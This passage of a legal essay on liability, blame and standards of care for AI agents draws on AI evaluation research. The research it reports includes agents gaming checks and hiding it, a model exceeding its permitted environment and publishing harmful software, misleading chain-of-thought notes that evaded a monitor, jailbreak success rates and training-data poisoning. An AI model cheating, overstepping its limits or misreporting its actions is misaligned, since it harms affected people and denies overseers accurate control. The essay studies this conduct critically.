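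Krook considers AI agents that hire humans. An agent with a credit card can already pay people through online platforms to do physical jobs, and one listing asked someone to bring a man in Barcelona a cold Pepsi. A courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb is normally innocent, and whoever sent him is guilty. If an AI agent sent him on its own initiative, there may be nobody to convict.

Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would create offenses for knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Punishing users who bypass safeguards is easy to justify because they act deliberately. Strict criminal liability for the workers seems harsh, because a courier who sees one parcel is much less likely to discover the plan than the user who started the agent.

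### Two opposite scales

These proposals all leave the AI system without rights. Other writers would use the ordinary sliding scale, giving a system more legal personhood as it becomes more autonomous, aware or capable of forming intentions. But separate legal status can protect the people behind an entity, as a corporation often protects its owners and managers from its debts. A system's maker would therefore gain more protection from lawsuits as the system became more capable.

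The law professor Nadia Batenka would invert the scale, so that a more autonomous system would have fewer rights and duties and its maker would be less shielded from liability. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, an essay on this proposal, compares a user who takes down the local power grid on a chatbot's advice with a highly autonomous system that takes it down by itself. On the ordinary scale, the developer is liable only in the chatbot case, and on Batenka's scale, only in the autonomous system's case.

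Some invented numbers show how each scale affects a maker's incentives. Suppose a system will cause $1 million of harm on average, and a $300,000 precaution would cut this to $400,000. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $600,000 of harm. Suppose also that under the ordinary scale, the maker is not liable for 20 percent of the harm if the system has little autonomy and 80 percent if it has a lot, and that the inverse scale swaps these figures.

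| Rule | Maker's saving from the precaution, low autonomy | Maker's saving from the precaution, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scale | $480,000 | $120,000 |
| Inverse scale | $120,000 | $480,000 |
| No shelter | $600,000 | $600,000 |

A maker who cares only about money will take the precaution when it saves more than $300,000. On the ordinary scale, it saves that much only for the system with little autonomy, and on the inverse scale only for the highly autonomous one. The inverse scale is better if autonomous systems threaten more harm, but a rule with no shelter gives the right incentive for both systems. Batenka might accept weaker incentives for simple systems to encourage innovation, but the victims of those systems would then bear part of the burden.

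The essay asks who would be liable if the developer were bankrupt, unknown or another AI. It also objects that a system capable of suffering might never gain rights because it was too autonomous. Batenka's scale is open to this objection because it ties the system's rights to its maker's liability. A legislature could hold makers fully liable and decide separately what protection a system deserves.

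The ordinary scale also equates autonomy with maturity. As a child becomes more responsible, his parents can reasonably supervise him less. An AI agent that acts with less supervision has not necessarily become more careful, so its autonomy alone is no reason to relieve its maker of responsibility.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, divides liability between human users and developers according to an agent's autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and its user is mostly liable. At levels 3 and 4, liability starts to shift toward developers. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and developers bear more of the liability. Interface is inconsistent about level 3, because elsewhere it treats users as still in charge at that level.

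British law on self-driving cars is the model for deciding who answers for harm done by an AI agent. When the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how it drives. An insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from the company responsible. These cars need official authorization, but AI agents have no equivalent, so users have more reason to choose an agent carefully.

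Interface's scheme assigns liability according to control, which is fairer than assigning it by how intelligent the system seems. The scheme would also give developers a reason to add safeguards such as user approval before each payment. Its main danger is that people may deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly because they expect the developer to pay. Interface recognizes this and would leave some liability with each side. It also accepts that nobody has a good test for sorting agents into levels.

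OpenAI would answer for the Medicare breach at every level of autonomy, because it was both developer and user. An agent's autonomy differs from a child's maturity in that it depends partly on how people set the agent up. OpenAI could have lowered the agent's level by requiring a person to approve each visit to a new website, without changing the underlying model. An agent's level on this scale is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent itself deserves blame.

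### Whether an AI agent could deserve blame

Krook considers holding AI agents criminally responsible and finds the idea unsatisfying in practice. An English case nearly raised the issue. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and it called the plan "very wise". He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. A human who had encouraged him like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge thought the chatbot's encouragement had contributed to the crime but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

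A legislature could give AI agents legal status, as legislatures have done for corporations, but that would not make them deserve blame. Many philosophers hold that deserving blame depends on the ability to respond to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it can recognize reasons, including moral ones, and adjust to at least some of them. A thief who ignores a good reason not to steal can still be to blame, because he was able to respond to it.

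Suppose an AI agent refuses to shut down a hospital's computers. Skeptics would say that training has made the agent likely to refuse, and that the patients' safety is not a reason for the agent. Others reply that responding to reasons just means changing one's conduct appropriately when the morally important facts change, including in unfamiliar situations. On this view, an agent could respond to reasons without having any feelings. The disagreement is hard to settle because an agent that imitated moral judgment well enough would behave just like one that had it.

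Psychopaths raise a similar problem for human responsibility, because they may know that other people call an act wrong and still not care. Morse, the critic of brain evidence, has argued that the law should excuse severe psychopaths because they cannot be guided by moral reasons. Courts generally convict them. If the courts are right, lacking a conscience would not by itself excuse an AI agent, though the agent would still need some understanding of what it was doing to be blamed.

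Another objection is that punishment means nothing to something that cannot suffer. Robert Sparrow made this argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Christian List argued in 2021 that AI systems, like organized groups, could in principle be fit to be held responsible. Courts do punish corporations, which feel nothing, but a corporate fine affects people who can suffer, since shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. A fine on an AI agent with no property would affect nobody.

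Sparrow's objection is stronger against punishment than against blame. A murderer who falls into a permanent coma can no longer suffer for his crime, but he is still to blame for it. Blame therefore depends more on whether an agent can respond to moral reasons than on whether it can suffer. Shutting down or retraining a dangerous agent is justified whether or not it can be blamed or punished, because it prevents harm, as recalling faulty brakes does.

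John Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a machine did but no one deserves punishment. They may then pick a scapegoat, such as the junior engineer who started the agent. Blaming the agent might spare the engineer, but it could also let the company off too lightly. When a thirty-year-old man talks a thirteen-year-old boy into burning down a barn, the boy's share of the blame does not reduce the man's. Likewise, even if an AI agent did one day deserve blame for a break-in, the company that ran it without safeguards would be no less at fault.

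## Measuring the capacities of AI agents that bear on blame

A legislature that wanted to grade AI agents by capacity would have to decide what to test. The three features of youth in *Roper* are a reasonable start. Justice Kennedy described juveniles as rash, easily led and unformed in character, and an examiner could test whether an agent is any of these. Courts also usually assume that a sixteen-year-old knows robbery is wrong and can tell his lawyer what he did, but an examiner would need to test an agent for both capacities.

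1. *Restraint.* Does the agent keep to its limits when breaking them would help it finish the task?
2. *Resistance to pressure.* Does it keep to them when users push it or other agents misbehave?
3. *Stability.* Does it behave the same way in different settings and after more training?
4. *Moral reasoning.* Can it recognize that an act is wrong, and does this change what it does?
5. *A true account of its own acts.* Can people rely on what it tells them about what it did and why?

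Researchers have tested parts of all five, mostly to make models safer and not to decide who deserves blame.

### Restraint when a goal is at stake

Most tests of restraint look for cheating, or "reward hacking", in which an agent passes an automatic check without properly doing the job. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

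Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide to be due to chance. Even at the best score, 0.8 percent, a company that ran the agent a million times on similar tasks could expect about 8,000 runs with cheating.

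An agent may also break a rule because the rule was unclear. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent under the ordinary instructions and 8.5 percent under the strictest, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more when the instructions told them not to. Much of the original cheating may have come from unclear rules, but a model that cheats after reading the list has less of an excuse.

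Cheating of this kind mostly spoils a test, but the AI company Anthropic found a more serious problem when its Claude models broke into real outside systems during its own security exercises. The models had been asked to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four such incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

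Anthropic attributed what happened to the models discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing the task recklessly, even where this could do harm. It found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. In *Roper*'s terms this looks more like rashness than a depraved character, but the comparison is loose, because a teenager who acted as Mythos 5 did would have trouble claiming that he acted on impulse. Each run involved at least ten hours of work, and Mythos 5 spent most of its run getting around obstacles to a plan it had settled on early.

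### Good reasoning without restraint

In people, cognitive capacity matures before psychosocial maturity, but both tend to improve through the teens. AI models need not improve at both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models cybersecurity tasks with defined limits and used another AI system to look for violations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat and that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). Five models are too few to rule out a modest trend, but the results show that a very capable model can still cheat. AISI suspects that training methods matter more than raw ability.

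An agent with poor restraint can raise its score on a reasoning test by cheating. Under the ordinary instructions, the models that Kouremetis tested passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. The pass rate alone would have overstated their skill, so any measure of an agent's reasoning needs a check for cheating.

The Mythos 5 incident offers a closer parallel to the maturity gap. Anthropic took the results the model had received during its run and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions, and in 72 percent it had described the results as part of a simulation. The 79 and 1 percent figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question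 and nobody had asked the original, but the difference is still very large.

So the model could interpret the evidence correctly when nothing was at stake, but misinterpreted it in the middle of a task. The usual explanation for such lapses in teenagers is fear, excitement or the presence of friends. The model's own earlier steps seem to have caused its error. An examiner who gave an agent only short, separate questions would miss the problem, just as an examiner can miss a teenager's weak self-control in a quiet interview.

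### Pressure from users and other agents

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to talk or trick models into breaking their rules. It reports that in its November 2026 contest, which covered 24 models, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent against the least resistant. But a user can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 0.3 percent chance of success, 500 attempts would succeed at least once about 78 percent of the time. A boy whose friends keep asking him to break a rule remembers their earlier requests and may get suspicious or annoyed, whereas a user can often start a new conversation, in which the model has no memory of the last one.

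The best evidence on pressure from other agents comes from a study that resembles Gardner and Steinberg's driving game. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, and varied what the agents saw of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat the graders had accepted, 94 percent cheated too.

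An accepted cheat also shows an agent what the graders allow, so some of this may come from learning the rules rather than giving in to pressure. Vaid tested that by changing only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when the label said it had failed, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Even on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

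These effects are much larger than the effect that the presence of peers had on adolescents in the driving game. That does not make the agents more like adolescents, because the driving game had no rule to break and no ready-made answer to copy, and an AI model may be inclined to continue whatever pattern is in front of it. But a model that hardly ever cheats alone may cheat most of the time in a team, so an examiner would have to test it in the kind of team it will work in.

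### Stability across contexts and training

An AI model's conduct can change even within a single run. Researchers at Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The model could follow the rule, but it soon became more likely to continue what it was already doing.

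More training can make a model worse or better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports experiments in which contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty across different subjects. Anthropic found that adding more exercises in good conduct made its models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. On Gray Swan's tracker, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent.

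A test result therefore applies to one version of a model in a certain range of settings. An examiner would have to repeat the tests after each round of training, and perhaps when the developer gave the model new tools. A juvenile's maturity changes slowly enough that a court doesn't need to reassess it every few weeks.

A juvenile's unstable character counts in his favor because it makes his crime weak evidence of what he will be like as an adult. By the same reasoning, an unstable AI agent's misconduct would be weak evidence of settled bad values, as a clean record would be of good ones. A juvenile's character normally settles with age, but an AI model does not mature on its own, so nobody can count on it to improve unless its developer works to improve it.

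### Moral judgment and moral conduct

An AI model's ability to answer well when asked whether an act is wrong may have little to do with its conduct. During a business exercise, Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. When AISI asked models afterward about their own cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model had considered in writing whether a step would be cheating and then taken it anyway.

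A better test is whether the model's conduct changes when the morally important facts change, which is roughly what Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility. Anthropic's replays come close to this. Researchers stopped the record shortly before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the harmful software, changed the evidence the model saw, and let it continue. With stronger signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the system might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it still went outside its permitted environment in about 45 percent.

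Researchers then inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet. In these replays Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, but in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized during its incident that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The model went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

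Both models therefore respond to some moral reasons. Mythos 5 changed course when the relevant fact was unmistakable, but carried on when the evidence was merely strong. In a human defendant this would look like willful blindness, and American courts often treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they had known it. However, Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading itself. The replays also have limits, because they began partway through a run in which the model had already gone wrong, and another AI system generated the responses the model received.

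### Self-report by AI systems

Anthropic's change of mind shows why a model's account of its reasons needs checking. Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026, after searching 141,006 runs. At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

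The later assessment tested those statements in several ways. Researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some risk, they asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7 percent it stopped or cut back what it was doing.

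Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in these notes. In the Mythos 5 case, one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the incident because the model's misleading notes led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. Matthew Mendel, the psychologist in the *Symonds* case, had a similar difficulty, since much of what he knew came from a defendant who had left things out.

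METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has collected cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts 25 that also involved deception, including five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in these 25 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so an investigator can usually establish what an agent did without asking it. It is much harder to establish why the agent did it, which a court would need to know to decide on blame.

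### From the model to one run

A judge at a *Miller* hearing has research on thousands of teenagers, but the defendant may be unlike most of them. No court could put Donyelle Black back outside the Dairy Queen at fifteen to see whether he would do the same thing again. Testers of an AI model start from a better position. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so testers can give the same model the same task repeatedly.

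Identical copies still behave differently. When AISI tested Mythos 5 on another security exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be about 11 to 35 percent. The model and the task were the same each time, and part of the difference between runs comes from chance. A model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, and a small difference early in a run can lead to a very different ending.

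A single good run is weak evidence that an agent can restrain itself. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real. A human who did this might get credit. But when researchers replayed the run, the model usually continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck.

The rate also depends heavily on the situation. The three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed came from a search of 141,006 runs, which covered several models and mostly ordinary exercises. But when Anthropic built an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Someone assessing one harmful run would need the rate for situations like the one in that run. Anthropic had no such rate before the incidents, because it had never tested an exercise that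 gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its limits.

Tests are also less informative if a model suspects it is being tested. In the exercise where Mythos 5 did serious harm about 80 percent of the time, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether a similar improvement in AISI's exercise came from better training or from the newer models noticing the test.

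A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. It may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This is weak evidence of what they would do to a real company, especially since Mythos 5 had written the same thing about a real company. Teenagers in a driving game also know that nobody will die, but psychologists can compare their behavior in the game with crash records. Records of AI agents' real conduct are only beginning to accumulate.

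Suppose that an agent with a cheating rate of 0.8 percent destroys a customer's files. As with young offenders, the base rate affects how much evidence an investigator should want before concluding that the agent ignored an instruction rather than misread it. But the log of that run is better evidence than the base rate, and replaying the run with a clearer instruction would help to separate the two explanations. The low rate affects how much trouble the company should have expected, but it does not make this run any less reckless.

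### Who should run the tests

A developer gains from a good result, which attracts customers and could save it money in court if a legislature tied liability to capacity. But only the developer has complete access to the model, its training and its records. Anthropic used all of these to assess its incidents and reached conclusions that hurt the company. This makes the conclusions more believable than reassuring ones would have been, for the same reason that courts give weight to a statement that damages the person who made it.

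Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

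The reason METR gave matters a good deal for grading responsibility. An agent that is harmless because it lacks the skill to do great damage has not shown restraint, just as a toddler who can't reach the matches has not shown self-control. If the agent becomes more skilled, its earlier safety record will be little help in predicting its behavior.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and they say none of their conclusions changed. METR got much more access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR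 could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. Some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse the audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last objection seems the strongest, because even though METR's October review showed independence, Anthropic could prevent another one by withdrawing access.

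Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. It also sells private tests to AI developers, so it has reasons not to offend them, although it has a written policy on conflicts of interest. AISI is a government body and doesn't need the developers' money.

If AI agents' test results ever affected liability, it would make sense for the court to appoint the first examiner, as Michigan does for insanity pleas. The examiner would need a legal right to access the model and its logs, and to publish the results without the developer's consent. Developers could still keep real trade secrets out of the public version, as long as the court and the injured person's experts could see them.

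## Setting a standard of care for AI agents

In negligence cases, courts decide how careful someone should have been by comparing adults with a reasonable person and children with a careful child of their own age. Nobody has settled what to compare an AI agent with, so a court could not determine how careful the agent should have been even if it had an accurate measurement of the agent's capacities.

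Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the legal standard for human behavior is also a useful guide for AI. American law judges people's behavior by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances, and AI systems increasingly work where human behavior has set the norm.

*The Reasonable Person in the Future* (Jeutner, 2024) examines the argument that AI will make the reasonable person standard obsolete. It separates machines that only carry out human decisions from agents that decide for themselves. The first kind raises few new problems, because a court can ask whether the user was careful. With an autonomous agent, the court may have to judge the agent's own conduct, and some writers would compare it with a "reasonable robot" instead of a person. Jeutner also discusses proposals to use big data to give everyone a personal standard. English judges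 rejected a personal standard for a farmer whose badly built haystack caught fire and burned his neighbor's cottages, partly because they couldn't measure one man's judgment. A company's logs might make an AI agent's judgment easier to measure, but that wouldn't reduce the harm to others when its judgment is poor.

### From strict liability to negligence

If a crane operator misjudges where to set down a steel frame and drops it on a passerby, the passerby has to prove the operator's negligence. If software running the crane makes the same mistake, the law treats the crane as a defective product and holds its maker strictly liable. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that this difference discourages companies from replacing dangerous people with safer machines. Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* includes the point in a broader principle of "AI legal neutrality", under which the law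 should not discriminate between AI and human behavior. The principle does not give AI rights, and the manufacturer would still be the one to pay damages.

Abbott supports the argument with an example in which a person causes one death per 100 million miles driven and a machine causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, together they cause 110 deaths. Making the machine ten times safer lowers the total to 101, but replacing the person with a second copy of the original machine lowers it to 20. Abbott concludes that once machines are safer than people, the law should prioritize getting them adopted over perfecting them.

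Under Abbott's rule, the manufacturer would first have to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that its system is safer on average than a person. The court would then ask, without examining the system's design, whether its act fell below what a reasonable person would have done. If the manufacturer predicted that its self-driving cars would cause one death every 200 million miles and they turned out to cause one every 50 million, it would again be strictly liable.

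The arithmetic is right, but it supports a negligence rule less than Abbott supposes. Suppose people crash 4 times per million miles and are careless in 3 of those crashes, while a machine crashes once. If all crashes cost the same, the machine's maker will pay a third of what human drivers pay, even if the maker is liable for every crash and the drivers only for careless ones. Strict liability would put the machine at a disadvantage only if it crashed more than 3 times per million miles, when it would be only slightly safer than people. American product law also usually requires proof of a defect, which protects makers from paying for every accident.

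The usual case for strict liability is that the maker is best placed to improve the product and to insure against the harm. Tilley's *Just Strict Liability* adds the moral argument that people in a community owe one another care, and that someone who hands that task to a thing that cannot care wrongs the others, even if the choice was reasonable. Tilley applies this to dynamite as well as to AI. The argument is persuasive for a nursing home that leaves its residents to a robot. It is weaker for driving, because a pedestrian mostly wants not to be hit, and a reliable machine may be better at avoiding that than a distracted human.

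### Judging people by the machine

Abbott's more radical proposal is to hold people to the machine's standard once machines are safer than people and practical to use. In his example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car going 40 miles an hour. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 88 feet before braking and needs roughly another 80 to stop, so the car hits the child. Today a court might well excuse the driver. Under the new standard, the family could show that the same car under automated control stops in about 100 feet, and the driver would be liable.

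Abbott accepts that a driver's best efforts would often not be enough, and replies that this is already true of below-average drivers. In *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), a Minnesota court held a 77-year-old man with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy. People could still drive at their own risk, and Abbott would make exceptions where an automated system was unavailable or too expensive, or where there was another strong reason not to use one.

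The comparison with below-average drivers is less convincing than it looks. A driver with failing eyes can leave driving to people who see well, but this rule would make nearly every human driver pay for accidents that no human could have avoided. The rule is easier to defend as a way of spreading losses through insurance than as a judgment that the driver was careless.

### Rival benchmarks and a single crash

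Under Abbott's proposal, courts would eventually compare an AI system with other AI systems, using the industry's customary, average or safest technology as the standard. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, objects that a human standard is too low for AI, and that many fields have too few AI systems to compare. Diamantis would therefore call a system negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same thing.

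Suppose human drivers crash 4 times per million miles, a new system crashes once, and its best rival crashes 0.8 times. The table also includes an invented rate of 2 for careful human drivers, and its figures are based on the two systems driving equal distances.

| Benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Does the new system, at 1, meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | 4 | Yes |
| Careful human driver | 2 | Yes |
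| Everyone combined, people driving 90 percent of miles | 3.69 | Yes |
| Everyone combined, people driving 2 percent of miles | 0.96 | No |
| Average of the two AI systems | 0.9 | No |
| Best rival | 0.8 | No |

The combined benchmark gets stricter as machines replace people, which Diamantis counts as an advantage. Using the best rival as the benchmark would be harsh, because every system but one would be negligent. The difference between 1 and 0.8 crashes per million miles may also be luck. Over ten million miles it comes to about ten crashes against eight, and chance often produces a gap of that size.

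These rates don't show whether the system was negligent in a particular crash. Suppose both systems drive the same 100 million miles, and the new one crashes 100 times and its rival 80 times. In 60 cases both crash, and no driver could have avoided the crash. Of the new system's other 40 crashes, both a careful person and the rival would have avoided 15, and only the rival would have avoided the remaining 25. The rival's other 20 crashes happen in situations that the new system handles safely.

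The new system's rate is 1 in all hundred cases, but its maker would be liable in 15 of them if the court compared each act with a careful person's, in 40 if it compared them with the rival's, and in all 100 if causing the crash were enough for liability. The court needs the car's log, and perhaps a replay of the scene with the rival's software, to find out which group a crash belongs to. If the system drove through a red light, its excellent average does not justify the injury to the person it hit. Diamantis's test is therefore better suited to deciding whether a system should be on the road than to deciding a single lawsuit.

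Abbott also judges individual acts separately from average performance. If self-driving cars hit fewer vehicles overall but more white ones, he would still judge a collision with a white car by negligence. He would not blame a human driver for a crash on black ice if the machine, usually safer, would have crashed there too. A good average can also hide serious weaknesses in particular conditions. *Ten Times Safer*, an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, would require automated driving to be about ten times safer than human driving overall and no worse in any set of operating conditions. The second requirement seems more important, because a perfect record in sunshine does little to protect people walking home in the rain.

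Courts could also judge the developer's choices instead of the system's conduct. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, discusses Choi's question of whether AI developers should be held to the reasonable person standard or to a professional standard like that for doctors. A jury decides what was reasonable under the first, while the profession sets the standard under the second. Custom is a poor guide for AI agents at present because models differ so widely in how often they cheat. Rachum Twaig (2020) proposes rules that set required levels of care in advance. A company that broke them would be liable, and one that met them would still be subject to the ordinary law. Courts would not have to invent a standard after each accident, but somebody would have to write the rules and keep them up to date.

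### The careful and competent driver

Britain has begun to write a standard of care for self-driving cars. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the transport secretary may authorize a vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or watching the road. The secretary must publish a statement of safety principles, aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at improving road safety overall. Each authorization specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle can drive itself. A single traffic infraction gives the secretary grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorization, even if the vehicle's overall record is good.

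The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*, published in June 2026, contains the draft statement, which sets the standard at that of a careful and competent driver, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department points out that this is already higher than the average driver's standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. Two law reform bodies had earlier considered three standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The people they consulted agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general.

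The department rejected a numerical target because too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to produce reliable figures, and crash counts come too late to inform a first authorization. It lists ten principles instead, most of them about behavior an examiner could test, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the limits of the vehicle's design. One principle is that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Abbott's tolerance for extra collisions with white cars would conflict with this principle if it were extended to a group such as cyclists.

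*Ten Times Safer* criticizes the standard because human driving caused more than 40,000 deaths in 2023. But drivers who were neither careful nor competent caused many of those deaths. *Better Than Whom?*, from the same newsletter, supports this point when it objects that the average includes drunk and texting drivers. A better criticism is that nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash, so it will be hard to check whether automated vehicles have matched them.

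American evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The department cites Waymo research that found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that such results will carry over to London's complicated streets. The draft statement partly meets this objection by requiring any comparison to be with sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in similar places.

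The standard does not yet govern any car. The part of the Act that contains it was still not in force in June 2026, and ministers cannot authorize a vehicle until Parliament has approved the statement. The consultation was due to close on September 9, and BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless passenger trials since May 2026. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve did not use the scheme when they began carrying paying passengers in London in September. They licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a human sits behind the wheel and is legally responsible for the journey.

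### Applying the child rules

No writer on AI liability seems to have proposed judging AI agents by the reasonable child standard. Scherer's comparison of AI systems with children is about who pays and which rights the systems get. Extending it to the standard of care is only an analogy, but it offers a way to test the idea that a court should expect less of an agent with limited capacities.

The argument for a lower standard is that an agent cannot take more care than its abilities allow. Suppose an agent clearing a company's storage deletes a file that another team needs. If nothing the agent could read or infer showed that the file was in use, calling it careless is like blaming an ordinary ten-year-old for a fire risk that only an adult would have seen.

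The child standard would make only a limited allowance, however, because it excuses poor understanding but not recklessness. Claude Mythos 5 might well fail it, since its copies recognized most of the signs that its targets were real. The standard is also higher for an unusually able child, so an agent that can read a thousand pages of documentation in a minute could owe more care than a person in some respects. In those respects, the child standard would be close to Abbott's reasonable robot standard.

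The main argument against leniency is that children have to grow up among other people, while a developer chooses when to release an agent. Children learn care partly by making mistakes, and their neighbors put up with some of the harm because every adult was once a child. A company can do much of an agent's training where it can't hurt anyone. Some training may require real streets or customers, but the company expects to profit from it and can pay for the damage.

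A lower standard would also give developers a bad incentive, because they decide what their agents can do, whereas parents can't reduce a ten-year-old's foresight to save money. If a company saved $50 by leaving out a check on who owns a file, and the court then excused the agent because it could not have known the owner, the company would gain from making the agent less careful.

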